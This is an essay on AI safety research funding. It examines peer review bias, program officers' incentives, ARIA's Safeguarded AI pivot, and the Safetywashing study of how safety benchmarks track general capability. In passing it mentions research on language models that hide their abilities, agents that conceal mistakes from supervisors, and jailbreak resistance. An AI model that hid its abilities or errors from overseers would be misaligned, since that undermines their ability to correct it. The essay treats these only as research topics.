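In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked scientists to choose between hypothetical projects and found that they preferred ones on which reviewers disagreed. The preference was strongest among scientists who knew the subject best. Taking this preference into account would change about 10 per cent of marginal funding decisions in a process like NIH's.

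### Novelty and closeness to the topic

Program officers normally match reviewers to proposals, which makes it hard to separate the reviewer's influence from the proposal's quality. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning reviewers in a grant competition they ran at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. Each of 142 faculty members scored about 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without seeing the applicants' names or one another's scores.

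To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what fraction of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The estimated score was 2.7 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, compared with an average score of 5.7. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the drop, while at lower levels a little more novelty raised the score. This estimate covers only the 689 scores given to proposals from inside the university. The team also could not assign novelty at random, so the most novel proposals may have scored lower because their ideas were worse.

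The reviewers whose publications were closest to a proposal's topic scored the proposal about one point lower than those whose publications were furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists were harsher because they noticed more flaws.

Researchers who take risks also seem to have more trouble renewing their grants. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied renewals of more than 100,000 NIH grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a project departed from the investigator's earlier work. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed markedly less often, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. A scientist who changes subject to work on frontier risk might face a similar penalty.

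Evidence from other funders is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study by Veugelers and colleagues that found a penalty for high-risk proposals at the European Research Council. It also cites work by Jian Wang and colleagues, who found that competitively funded projects were more novel on average. That advantage held only for high-status scientists and reversed for low-status ones, so the average is little reassurance for a young group with an unusual idea.

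### Harsh experts and kind ones

The published version of Li's study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants in their own area, which seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because close reviewers might just have been citing better scientists, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who had more influence.

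In Li's 2013 draft, each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. But close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones, judged by later citations. Li concluded that the benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Excluding close reviewers would have lowered the quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

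The two settings differed in ways that could explain why close experts were harsh in one and kind in the other. The medical school reviewers read anonymous proposals of about six pages, and the top 12 applicants each won $2,500. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, and the grants averaged $1.7 million. Li counted reviewers as close to applicants whose work they had already found useful. Experts may well judge familiar methods strictly but still favor people whose work they know. Both studies suggest that specialists judge quality better, so a funder who excludes them to avoid bias also loses information.

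### What happens when reviewers compare scores

Reviewers may become more cautious once they learn what others think. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, had 369 reviewers score 97 medical research proposals, then showed most of the reviewers invented scores attributed to others. Those who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points on an eight- or nine-point scale, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by an average of 0.45.

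Part of that gap may arise because reviewers who had given the top score could not see a higher one. Among reviewers whose first score was in the middle of the scale, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up. The gap widened again, to 0.91 down and 0.51 up, when the team compared the same reviewers' responses to different proposals. The downward changes were consistently larger, but how much larger is uncertain.

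*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that it made no measurable difference whether the invented scores were attributed to people in a similar field. If that holds for AI, a low score from a roboticist could lower a frontier-risk specialist's opinion of a proposal as much as a low score from another frontier-risk specialist.

Evidence from real discussions is consistent with this. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), Haining Wang reviews a study by Carpenter and colleagues in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. In another study, by Fogelholm and colleagues, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' earlier scores. NSF's recent decision to allow awards without a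 panel discussion may therefore do less harm than it seems. But discussion also lets a specialist explain why an unfamiliar topic matters. An agency can keep that benefit by collecting independent scores before the discussion and leaving them on the record.

### Applying this to AI safety

None of these experiments involved a panel for AI safety grants. NSF's call for SLES proposals doesn't name the reviewers, and the agency removes their names from the comments it sends to applicants, so neither the call nor the comments show how many reviewers knew much about frontier risk. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the reviews but had no vote. The claim that such panels cause drift is an inference from other sciences and from the criteria reviewers were told to apply.

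An expert in software verification might mark down the proposal on language models that hide their abilities because it lacks rigour, then give an 8 to a clean proof that a robot will stop in time. NSF's criteria did not require the reviewer to consider whether either project would reduce risk from frontier AI.

Adding the question to the criteria might not be enough. *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* (2004), by Guetzkow, Lamont and Mallard, draws on interviews with reviewers of fellowship applications. Only one of the programs mentioned originality in its guidelines, yet almost all the reviewers cared about it. Few showed "concern for or even knowledge of" those guidelines (quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 2026). Computer scientists may follow guidelines more closely, but a program officer shouldn't assume that reviewers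 have absorbed a criterion because it was in the call.

The medical experiments give mixed evidence on whether a robotics panel would reject work on frontier risk. If distant reviewers miss flaws, roboticists might be too generous to proposals about language models and too strict with those about robotics. The penalty for novelty would work against novel proposals on frontier risk, and it was the larger effect in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment. The net effect could vary by proposal, since some work on frontier risk is novel and some repeats a familiar test on a newer model. A lone specialist might also be the harshest reader of proposals in their own area, and the program officer could easily mistake that strictness for an expert's warning.

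Recruiting more specialists may be difficult because frontier risk is a young specialty, and its researchers probably share many funders, employers and co-authors. Suppose 40 people in a country could competently judge a proposal on deceptive models. If 15 of them are applying in the same round and 13 others have recently worked with an applicant, only 12 remain, and half of those may be too busy. The same conflict-of-interest rule excludes a much larger share of the informed reviewers in a small field like this than in a large one like robotics, and their replacements will know less about the topic. Li's estimate of a 3 per cent loss comes from biomedicine, where replacements are plentiful, so the loss in AI safety could be greater.

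### The case for outsiders

A panel made up entirely of frontier-risk specialists might favor applicants with ties to its members. *Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) examined 37,073 applications to the European Research Council and found that reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who shared their citizenship or country of work. Superior knowledge of those applicants was unlikely to explain the higher scores. *Connections and Scientific Grants* (Hu and Huang, 2022) found that researchers connected to a panel member were more likely to win grants from China's national science foundation. Shared employers and funders could plausibly have a similar effect in AI safety.

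Specialists can also share a mistaken assumption without favouring anyone. If they all believe that a model's behaviour in an invented scenario predicts its behaviour in ordinary use, they might fund ten versions of the same test. A statistician or psychologist would ask whether the model was merely responding to the wording. The House committee leaders who called AI safety findings self-referential had a similar concern. A funder may reasonably accept some drift towards conventional work to get that kind of criticism.

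Many scientists also see peer review as a defence against political interference. Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, reports that NSF's plan for an office to study and change its review methods has raised fears of this. A reform that lets fewer people decide can help unusual proposals get funded, but it can also make it easier for an official to steer grants for political reasons.

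### Comparing the remedies

In *New Science's Report on the NSF* (2026), Faherty argues that nobody can yet judge most proposals for changing the agency, because there has been too little experimentation in science funding.

The most obvious remedy is a panel that mixes specialists and outsiders. Li's results support keeping close experts despite their bias, but giving specialists two of eight seats may change little if the agency averages everyone's scores. If the two specialists give a proposal 9 and the other six reviewers give it 5, it averages 6 and loses to one that everyone scored 7. The mix may not have much effect on disagreement, either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most effects of factors such as reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to one another on agreement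 were small.

Stone says NSF will also experiment with distributed review, which usually means that applicants review one another's proposals. That would save staff time, but the reviewers would come from the same mix of disciplines as the applicants. In a programme that attracts mostly conventional work, conventional researchers would review most of the proposals.

Scoring relevance and merit separately would make better use of a mixed panel, because AI safety specialists could score relevance and experts in the method could score rigour, without either group guessing about the other's subject. The agency would then have to keep the scores apart. Wang cites work by Franzoni and colleagues showing that reviewers give criteria uneven, unstated weights when they combine them into an overall judgement. A relevance gate in the call avoids this by settling relevance before reviewers score merit.

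The most relevant test is of the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the panel would reject. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine learning conference, which publishes its reviewers' scores, and examined which ones it should have added if it had accepted 10 per cent more. Papers with the highest average scores later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. Choosing the papers with one enthusiastic reviewer worked about as well as choosing at random.

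This result counts against the general claim that a lone supporter knows something the panel doesn't. But Wang inferred support from scores rather than observing reviewers use real tickets, and couldn't find citation records for about 30 per cent of the rejected papers. Average citations also can't show whether lone supporters are better at finding the rare breakthrough. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given its reviewers such a vote since 2017, but the published study of its scheme examines how grantees perceive risk and doesn't compare the scheme's results with those of other selection rules.

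A funder worried about drift could instead give tickets only to the specialists on a panel and require them to explain how the project addresses a stated threat model. If every member of a panel with eight roboticists and two specialists gets a ticket, roboticists hold four-fifths of the tickets and may use them to rescue more robotics proposals. Restricting tickets to specialists would target the panel's lack of knowledge instead of its caution. Wang's test provides little evidence about this restricted version, since citations don't measure relevance to frontier risk.

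The argument for partial lotteries is that panels are bad at ranking proposals near the funding line. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of NIH grants in which scores helped to predict results only for the top 2 per cent. Scores were almost useless for the rest of the top 20 per cent, a range that includes the usual cut-off. In an Australian study that Wang describes, Graves and colleagues estimated that 59 per cent of 620 winning applications would sometimes have lost with different reviewers.

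New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery to choose among applications in one scheme, after reviewers have removed the weak ones. A lottery prevents a panel's taste from counting against unusual proposals, but it doesn't make the winners more relevant. If a quarter of the proposals in the lottery concern frontier risk, on average a quarter of the winners will too. A lottery therefore reduces drift only if someone has already screened the proposals for relevance.

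Agencies could also pay outside specialists for written advice. A researcher who can't vote because of ties to an applicant could still disclose those ties and write a page on how the project bears on the threat model. That would give the panel some of the expertise that Li found valuable while limiting the effect of bias. Two such notes on each of 100 proposals, at $500 a note, would cost $100,000, or 1 per cent of a $10 million round. Company researchers may know the most about frontier models but might be reluctant to recommend research that could embarrass their employers. None of the studies above tests paid advice of this kind.

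An agency could start to fill that gap with records it already creates. It could note each reviewer's field, ask for separate scores on relevance and rigour, and publish the totals without names. A round of 100 proposals, each with four reviewers, would produce 400 reviews, a little over half as many as Lane and colleagues had. That might be enough to show whether roboticists and frontier-risk specialists rate the relevance of the same proposals differently.

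## What program officers are rewarded for

NSF panels only advise, so a program officer can correct for a panel's preferences by recommending a lower-ranked proposal that is more directly relevant to frontier risk. Whether officers do this depends partly on what their employers reward.

### Two versions of the job

NSF's program officers are scientists and engineers. According to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, some are permanent staff and others are "rotators", academics on temporary leave who serve for two to four years. Besides the reviews, NSF (2017) expects officers to consider factors such as building capacity in a promising new area and the geographic distribution of awards. An officer can usually find an official reason to favour the work they prefer, whether that is frontier risk or something else.

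Program officers have a heavy workload. NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in fiscal 2025 and made 8,377 awards, according to figures reproduced by Monmouth University. NSF reported a contractor's preliminary 2003 estimate that officers spent about 55 per cent of their time on merit review.

Program managers have more power at agencies modeled on the Pentagon's DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes managers who join from a university, company or other agency for three to five years, design a program around a technical target, choose the projects and then revise or cancel them. At ARPA-E, the energy department's version, the design stage can take 18 months of a three-year term, so most managers create only one program. The law (*42 U.S.C. § 16538*) also requires the head of ARPA-E to end programs that are not achieving their goals.

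### Why officers might favour conventional work

In the 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which an organisation comes to serve its procedures or measures instead of its purpose. An organisation needs officials who follow rules reliably, so it trains and promotes people who do. In time they value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases that the rule-makers never foresaw. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because he had not lived in the country for five continuous years, having spent part of that time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition.

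Merton also blamed career structures. Officials who expect steady promotion and a pension have much to lose by breaking a rule and little to gain. In a grant agency, such officials might fund the highest-scoring proposals even when nobody asked reviewers to score relevance to frontier risk.

The principal-agent account explains similar behaviour without assuming that anyone has forgotten the purpose. A principal relies on an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. David Guston applied the idea to American science policy in 1996, with Congress as the principal and scientists as its agents. The program officer works between them. A legislator can read that a university won $800,000 for "robust perception", but would need expert help to judge whether the work could make a frontier model safer.

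The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 what can happen when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. For a program officer, the measured parts probably include these:

| What superiors and legislators can see | Why it favours conventional work |
|---|---|
| Money committed on time | Established groups have proposals ready, and an officer can quickly find people to review them |
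| Number of proposals | A broad call attracts more, which the agency can cite as proof of demand |
| Awards that match panel scores | High scores from an established field justify an award without further explanation |
| Absence of scandal | A failed experiment on deceptive AI could embarrass the agency, but few people will ever hear about a good proposal it rejected |

Congress has good reasons to care about all four measures. Following the scores, for example, makes it harder for an officer to fund friends. Staff appraisals are private, so it is unclear how much each measure affects an officer's career at NSF.

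NSF also has some safeguards against excessive caution. It encourages officers to recommend high-risk projects, according to NSF's *Merit Review*, and officers who depart from a ranking have little to fear from formal appeals. In the mid-2010s, the agency declined 37,000 to 38,000 proposals a year and usually received 30 to 50 requests for reconsideration. In fiscal 2016 it received 25 and upheld the rejection in every case. These figures don't include informal complaints, such as an angry phone call to a division director.

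Committees of outside experts also examine each major NSF programme every four or five years, including its mix of awards. They could look for drift, but SLES had only two planned rounds, so their advice would probably have come too late to change its awards.

### What happens when officers depart from the scores

Nobody seems to have published how often NSF officers depart from their panels' rankings. *Examination of the scientific review process* (2015), a critique of grant review, describes them as "very reluctant to deviate" even though no rule stops them, but gives no figures. Officers can sometimes fund a more relevant project without accepting a lower score. In fiscal 2003, NSF turned down $1.44 billion worth of proposals rated as highly as the average award.

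Officers can also bypass panels. Under the 2016 rules, they could use a scheme called EAGER to give an early, untested idea up to $300,000 over two years without outside review. The computing directorate, which later ran SLES, spent $34.6 million that year on EAGER and a similar scheme for urgent research, according to NSF. That was more than three times SLES's planned annual budget.

Wang describes a study by Danthi and colleagues of 165 grants that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded with stimulus money and that its usual cut-off would have excluded. Those grants had no clear disadvantage in citations per dollar compared with 458 grants that had met the cut-off.

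The most detailed evidence on discretion comes from ARPA-E, which collects outside reviews but lets program directors decide what to fund. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, obtained the scores of 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which directors selected 31 per cent. They worked out which proposals would have won if each program had funded those with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, worth $393 million in total, 55 per cent would not have been funded under that rule. If directors had ignored the scores entirely, the figure would have been closer to 69 per cent.

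Directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and low scores from other reviewers did not seem to deter them. This resembles a golden ticket, except that the director decides which enthusiastic reviewer to believe. Staff also said a director might discount a reviewer whose expertise was far from the topic. An AI safety officer could do the same with a roboticist's low score for a proposal on language models.

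ARPA-E's reviewers scored each project separately on its impact on the agency's mission, its scientific merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. The scores for mission impact and merit helped predict which proposals directors chose, while those for qualifications and management predicted little or nothing. If AI program officers behaved similarly, established groups would gain less from their track records.

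The projects that directors rescued did about as well as the others on publications, patents and commercial activity. These are short-term measures, and nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have produced. Goldstein and Kearney's study is evidence that discretion can counter a panel's caution, but it doesn't show that discretion prevents drift, because they did not test whether the funded projects stayed close to the agency's mission. Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some of the companies ARPA-E funded.

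Goldstein and Kearney think fixed terms help, because directors can't build a long career at ARPA-E by making safe choices. But NSF's rotators also leave after a few years, so short terms alone probably don't make officers bold. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the parts of the ARPA model work best together, and that discretion may achieve less without active project management. They note that nobody has tested this.

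They also think the model needs a mission with measurable goals. One ARPA-E programme on electricity storage required a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The risk of losing control of a frontier model has no comparable number. A manager who needs quarterly milestones might substitute something countable, such as the share of attacks that a safety filter blocks, which would repeat the goal displacement with a new measure.

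An agency's director can also use their discretion to redirect the whole agency. After Tony Tether became DARPA's director in 2001, academic researchers' share of its funding fell by half while the total stayed level.

### NSF's officers since 2023

NSF listed four program officers for SLES from three computing divisions: one from information and intelligent systems, two from computing and communication foundations, and one from computer and network systems. They brought a wide range of expertise, though not necessarily any in frontier risk. No single officer was responsible for the programme in the way an ARPA manager would be, so no one in particular would be accountable if it drifted.

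NSF's officers have since gained formal freedom, but they probably no longer have the time to use it. The agency lost a substantial fraction of them in 2025, including many rotators, according to Granted AI. Suppose a division loses one officer in three while the number of proposals stays the same. If merit review used to take 55 per cent of each officer's time, it would now take more than 80 per cent. NSF's decision to require fewer reviews will save some of that time, but hurried officers are still likely to rely on the scores.

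Under the new rules, an officer can replace a missing outside review with one from a qualified NSF employee. The University of Utah describes this as an option for rare cases, while Granted AI's *NSF Cuts Grant Solicitations in Half and Overhauls Peer Review* presents it as generally available. Internal review could help research on frontier risk if NSF employed specialists in the subject. Otherwise, it would give more weight to the disciplines already represented on its staff.

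NSF has also limited panel summaries for unsuccessful applicants to three to five sentences, which makes it harder for outsiders to see why a relevant proposal lost. The National Science Board, which oversees the agency, wants more detailed reviews and a clearer link between award portfolios and agency strategy, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. A clearer link would reduce drift from frontier risk only if the agency's strategy included frontier risk.

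### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also gives its programme directors wide discretion. One of them, David Dalrymple, launched a £59 million programme, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann summarises the original aim in a revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple wanted to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. That would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system for verifying that it is safe. The purpose was to reduce the risks of advanced AI, although Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, also stressed "progress and productivity" when ARIA (2024) announced the programme.

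ARIA planned to award £18 million, about 30 per cent of the budget, to a single non-profit that would develop the machine learning. It made the award conditional on strong governance that would keep the organisation's decisions in line with the programme's mission. ARIA funded a first phase in which up to five teams could spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

ARIA then cancelled the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues, shortly before applications closed, that there would probably be no winner. Frontier models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities the money was meant to buy would soon exist anyway. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and Gur agreed. An officer whose main task was to spend the budget on time would probably have picked the best applicant.

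ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical proofs about software and other systems. It later dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, said the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

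There is a good case that Dalrymple's discretion prevented waste, and perhaps drift. A funder concerned with frontier risk should avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. The new projects include work on containing AI agents, and better-defended software could limit the damage from AI-assisted attacks.

But formal verification is also an established field. DARPA used it more than a decade ago to protect systems including a crewed helicopter, in a programme led by Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA. Another of the eight projects aims to protect code on millions of Android devices, which would be worthwhile even without frontier AI. ARIA's programme has largely given up trying to change how developers deploy powerful models. I would call this a change of strategy with some risk of drift, since ARIA announced the change, explained it and kept the original plan available, though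 a less careful director could have redirected the money just as quickly.

Discretion also makes conflicts of interest more serious. On 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to ARIA chair Matt Clifford's plan to stay in the post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic (the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford had resigned by 7 September, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of influencing Safeguarded AI.

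### Changing the rewards

A funder could start by having officers apply a written mission test to every proposal they want to fund. One useful question is whether the project would be just as valuable if frontier AI did not exist. For the Android project, the answer might be "nearly", and the officer would have to explain why it still belonged in the programme.

Officers should give reasons for every award, including those that follow the panel's ranking. If they have to explain only departures from the ranking, following it will always be less work. Writing half a page for each of nine awards a year, the number planned for SLES, would take a day or two. Officers might paste in the same paragraph each time, so a supervisor who understands frontier risk should question them about a few awards chosen at random.

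Longer terms would let officers see the results of their choices. An ARPA-E director who spends half of a three-year term designing a programme will usually leave before its three-year projects end. A six-year term would solve that problem, but it might bring back some of the caution Merton described, and the officer's knowledge of AI could be out of date by the end. An agency could instead offer a three-year term, renewable once if the officer's grants still address the original risk.

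Specialist hires would help officers recognise relevant work, including proposals that a panel had misunderstood. ARPA agencies can hire outside the usual civil service rules and pay more, which helps when AI companies want to hire the same people. Those specialists may hope to return to the companies, so they should not decide on grants that could benefit a recent or likely future employer.

Annual appraisals could give officers credit for stopping weak projects. Even at ARPA-E, budgets and timelines were more likely to grow than shrink, although projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. Letting officers spend the savings on the same mission would keep a cancellation from shrinking their programme. This would be better than a quota for cancellations, which would only create another measure to game. University teams would need some protection, such as six months'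 notice, because a cancelled grant can leave a doctoral student without a salary.

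## Judging funded work by publications and benchmarks

A grant can match the funder's goal when the program officer approves it and drift afterwards. Suppose a university team wins three years of funding to find out whether AI agents hide their mistakes from the people supervising them. Nobody has a good collection of hidden mistakes, so the team must build one, but several tests already exist for whether a language model answers factual questions truthfully. A doctoral student on the team publishes two papers using those tests, the annual reports list both, and by the third year most of the team's work is about factual accuracy.

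### The pressure to publish

Some invented numbers illustrate why the student might do this. With a ready dataset, the student can submit a paper every six months, each with a 60 per cent chance of acceptance. Building a new test takes 18 months per paper, and the chance of acceptance is only 40 per cent because reviewers have no earlier results to compare it with. Over three years, the student would publish an average of 3.6 papers using ready datasets and 0.8 building new tests. A student who needs three papers to get a job therefore has a reason to use a ready dataset. A funder who judges the grant by its publications adds to that pressure, which is another case of goal displacement, here among grantees.

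Nobody seems to have followed AI safety grants from proposal to publication to see how often this happens, but there is indirect evidence that researchers often test what is easy to test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68 per cent of the safety benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring method) it reviewed rely on single exchanges with a model. Single exchanges are easy to collect and score, but an agent that hides a mistake may do so over dozens of steps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language model benchmarks. In 27 per cent of cases, the developers had chosen at least some of their examples for convenience. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

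Researchers also tend to test older or weaker models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best public model at the time of each test. The median gap was about 10 points on an index of general capability, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't include test dates. Among 746 that do, the median was 3.5 points. The papers came from fields such as medicine, law and education, not from safety grants, but safety researchers on university budgets also have reasons to use cheap models.

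Publication pressure doesn't always cause drift. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that universities may be well suited to interpretability research, because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to papers. A funder can expect less drift on topics like this than on ones that need a new test or an expensive model.

### The safetywashing study

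In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether better scores on safety benchmarks, which look like progress on safety, mostly reflect a model's general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They suggest this happens partly because researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, but they don't measure how often researchers do so.

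Their method has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They used 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense.
2. Standardise each column so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). Each model's weighted total is its capabilities score.
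4. Arrange each safety benchmark so that a higher score means safer, then calculate its Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This compares only the order of the models. It is 100 per cent if the two orders are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other.

In this invented example, five models take two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capabilities score | Answers people prefer | Attacks resisted |
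|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.8 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −0.9 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0.0 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 2.3 | 65 | 50 |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model E's standardised knowledge score is (80 − 60) / 14.1 = 1.41. Its standardised maths score is 1.79. The first principal component of two positively correlated columns gives each a weight of 0.71, so E's capabilities score is 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.79, or about 2.3.

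When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6S / (n³ − n), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. On the preference test, only D and E swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On the attack test, S is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. A developer could probably raise the preference score just by training a more capable model, but that probably wouldn't help against attacks.

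Ren and colleagues ran this analysis on 26 chat models. The first principal component accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in capability scores, so a single number summarised them fairly well. These are some of the results:

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
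| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that people prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |
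| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The strong negative correlations are a different kind of warning, because more capable models did worse on those benchmarks.

To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests meant to measure similar things. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. The capability benchmarks' average correlation with one another was 67.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points. A safety benchmark in that range correlates with the capability benchmarks about as strongly as they do with each other. The team treated anything below 40 per cent as low.

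They don't derive that figure, but it is nearly two standard deviations below the average. It should not be treated as a sharp line, because with 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 40 per cent would be compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70 per cent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the models came from the same families.

### What the correlations leave open

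Research that uses a highly correlated benchmark can still be useful. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated confidence matches what happens. Across chat models, it was 95.5 per cent correlated with accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. Most grants pay for a method, not a new model, so the fair test is whether the method improves safety when the model stays the same.

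Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to that rule. Early work on image classifiers used robustness measures that controlled for general performance, and later researchers moved away from them. They also argue that if a safety property improves with capability, developers will probably get it anyway, so safety researchers should choose problems that will persist. This is a good reason to prefer some grants over others, but only if the trend continues in future models and the improvement arrives before the harm does.

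The study is less convincing on scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. The benchmarks in this category were sets of hard questions, including GPQA, a graduate-level science test with a correlation of 77.7 per cent. But GPQA's questions are hard so that researchers can test whether people can get true answers from a more knowledgeable system. A model's own score on those questions is bound to depend on its capability, so a funder can learn little from it about whether the supervision worked.

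A low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark relevant to frontier risk. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of around zero. Several bias benchmarks also had low correlations, but bias in ordinary loan decisions isn't a frontier risk. A funder could require low correlations throughout its portfolio and still have all of its money drift away from frontier risk. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality.

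The lead authors work at the Center for AI Safety, which has its own view of what the field should study. The paper calls alignment theory, which works backwards from large risks to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning, but the correlations don't establish that. The team also tested several benchmarks that its members had helped create. One of them, ETHICS, had among the highest correlations, which is some reassurance that the team didn't go easy on its own work.

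### Newer evidence on safety benchmarks

The models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, but safety benchmarks still have problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of those in detail. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, usually ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often did not. The findings held when the team analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

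A concept like bias may cover several different things, so weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made, as Desai and colleagues point out. But it does mean that a grantee who reports progress on "bias" or "refusal" has to say which kind. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Those scores are often the only bias results in recent commercial model releases.

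The choice of scoring method can greatly change a benchmark result. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested every combination of the prompts and scoring methods from five benchmarks on 13 open models. One benchmark's own scoring method rated 97 per cent of answers to its prompts unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated only about 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scoring method generally shifted the results more than changing the prompts did, though the researchers call that comparison suggestive because they had so few models. A grantee who switched scoring methods between annual reports could appear to have made a great deal of progress.

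Some scores are also easy to get without any skill. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, better than five of the 21 models they tested. They also found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it disappeared when they had 18 models. This is a reason to be cautious about any correlation based on a few models, including those in the 2024 study.

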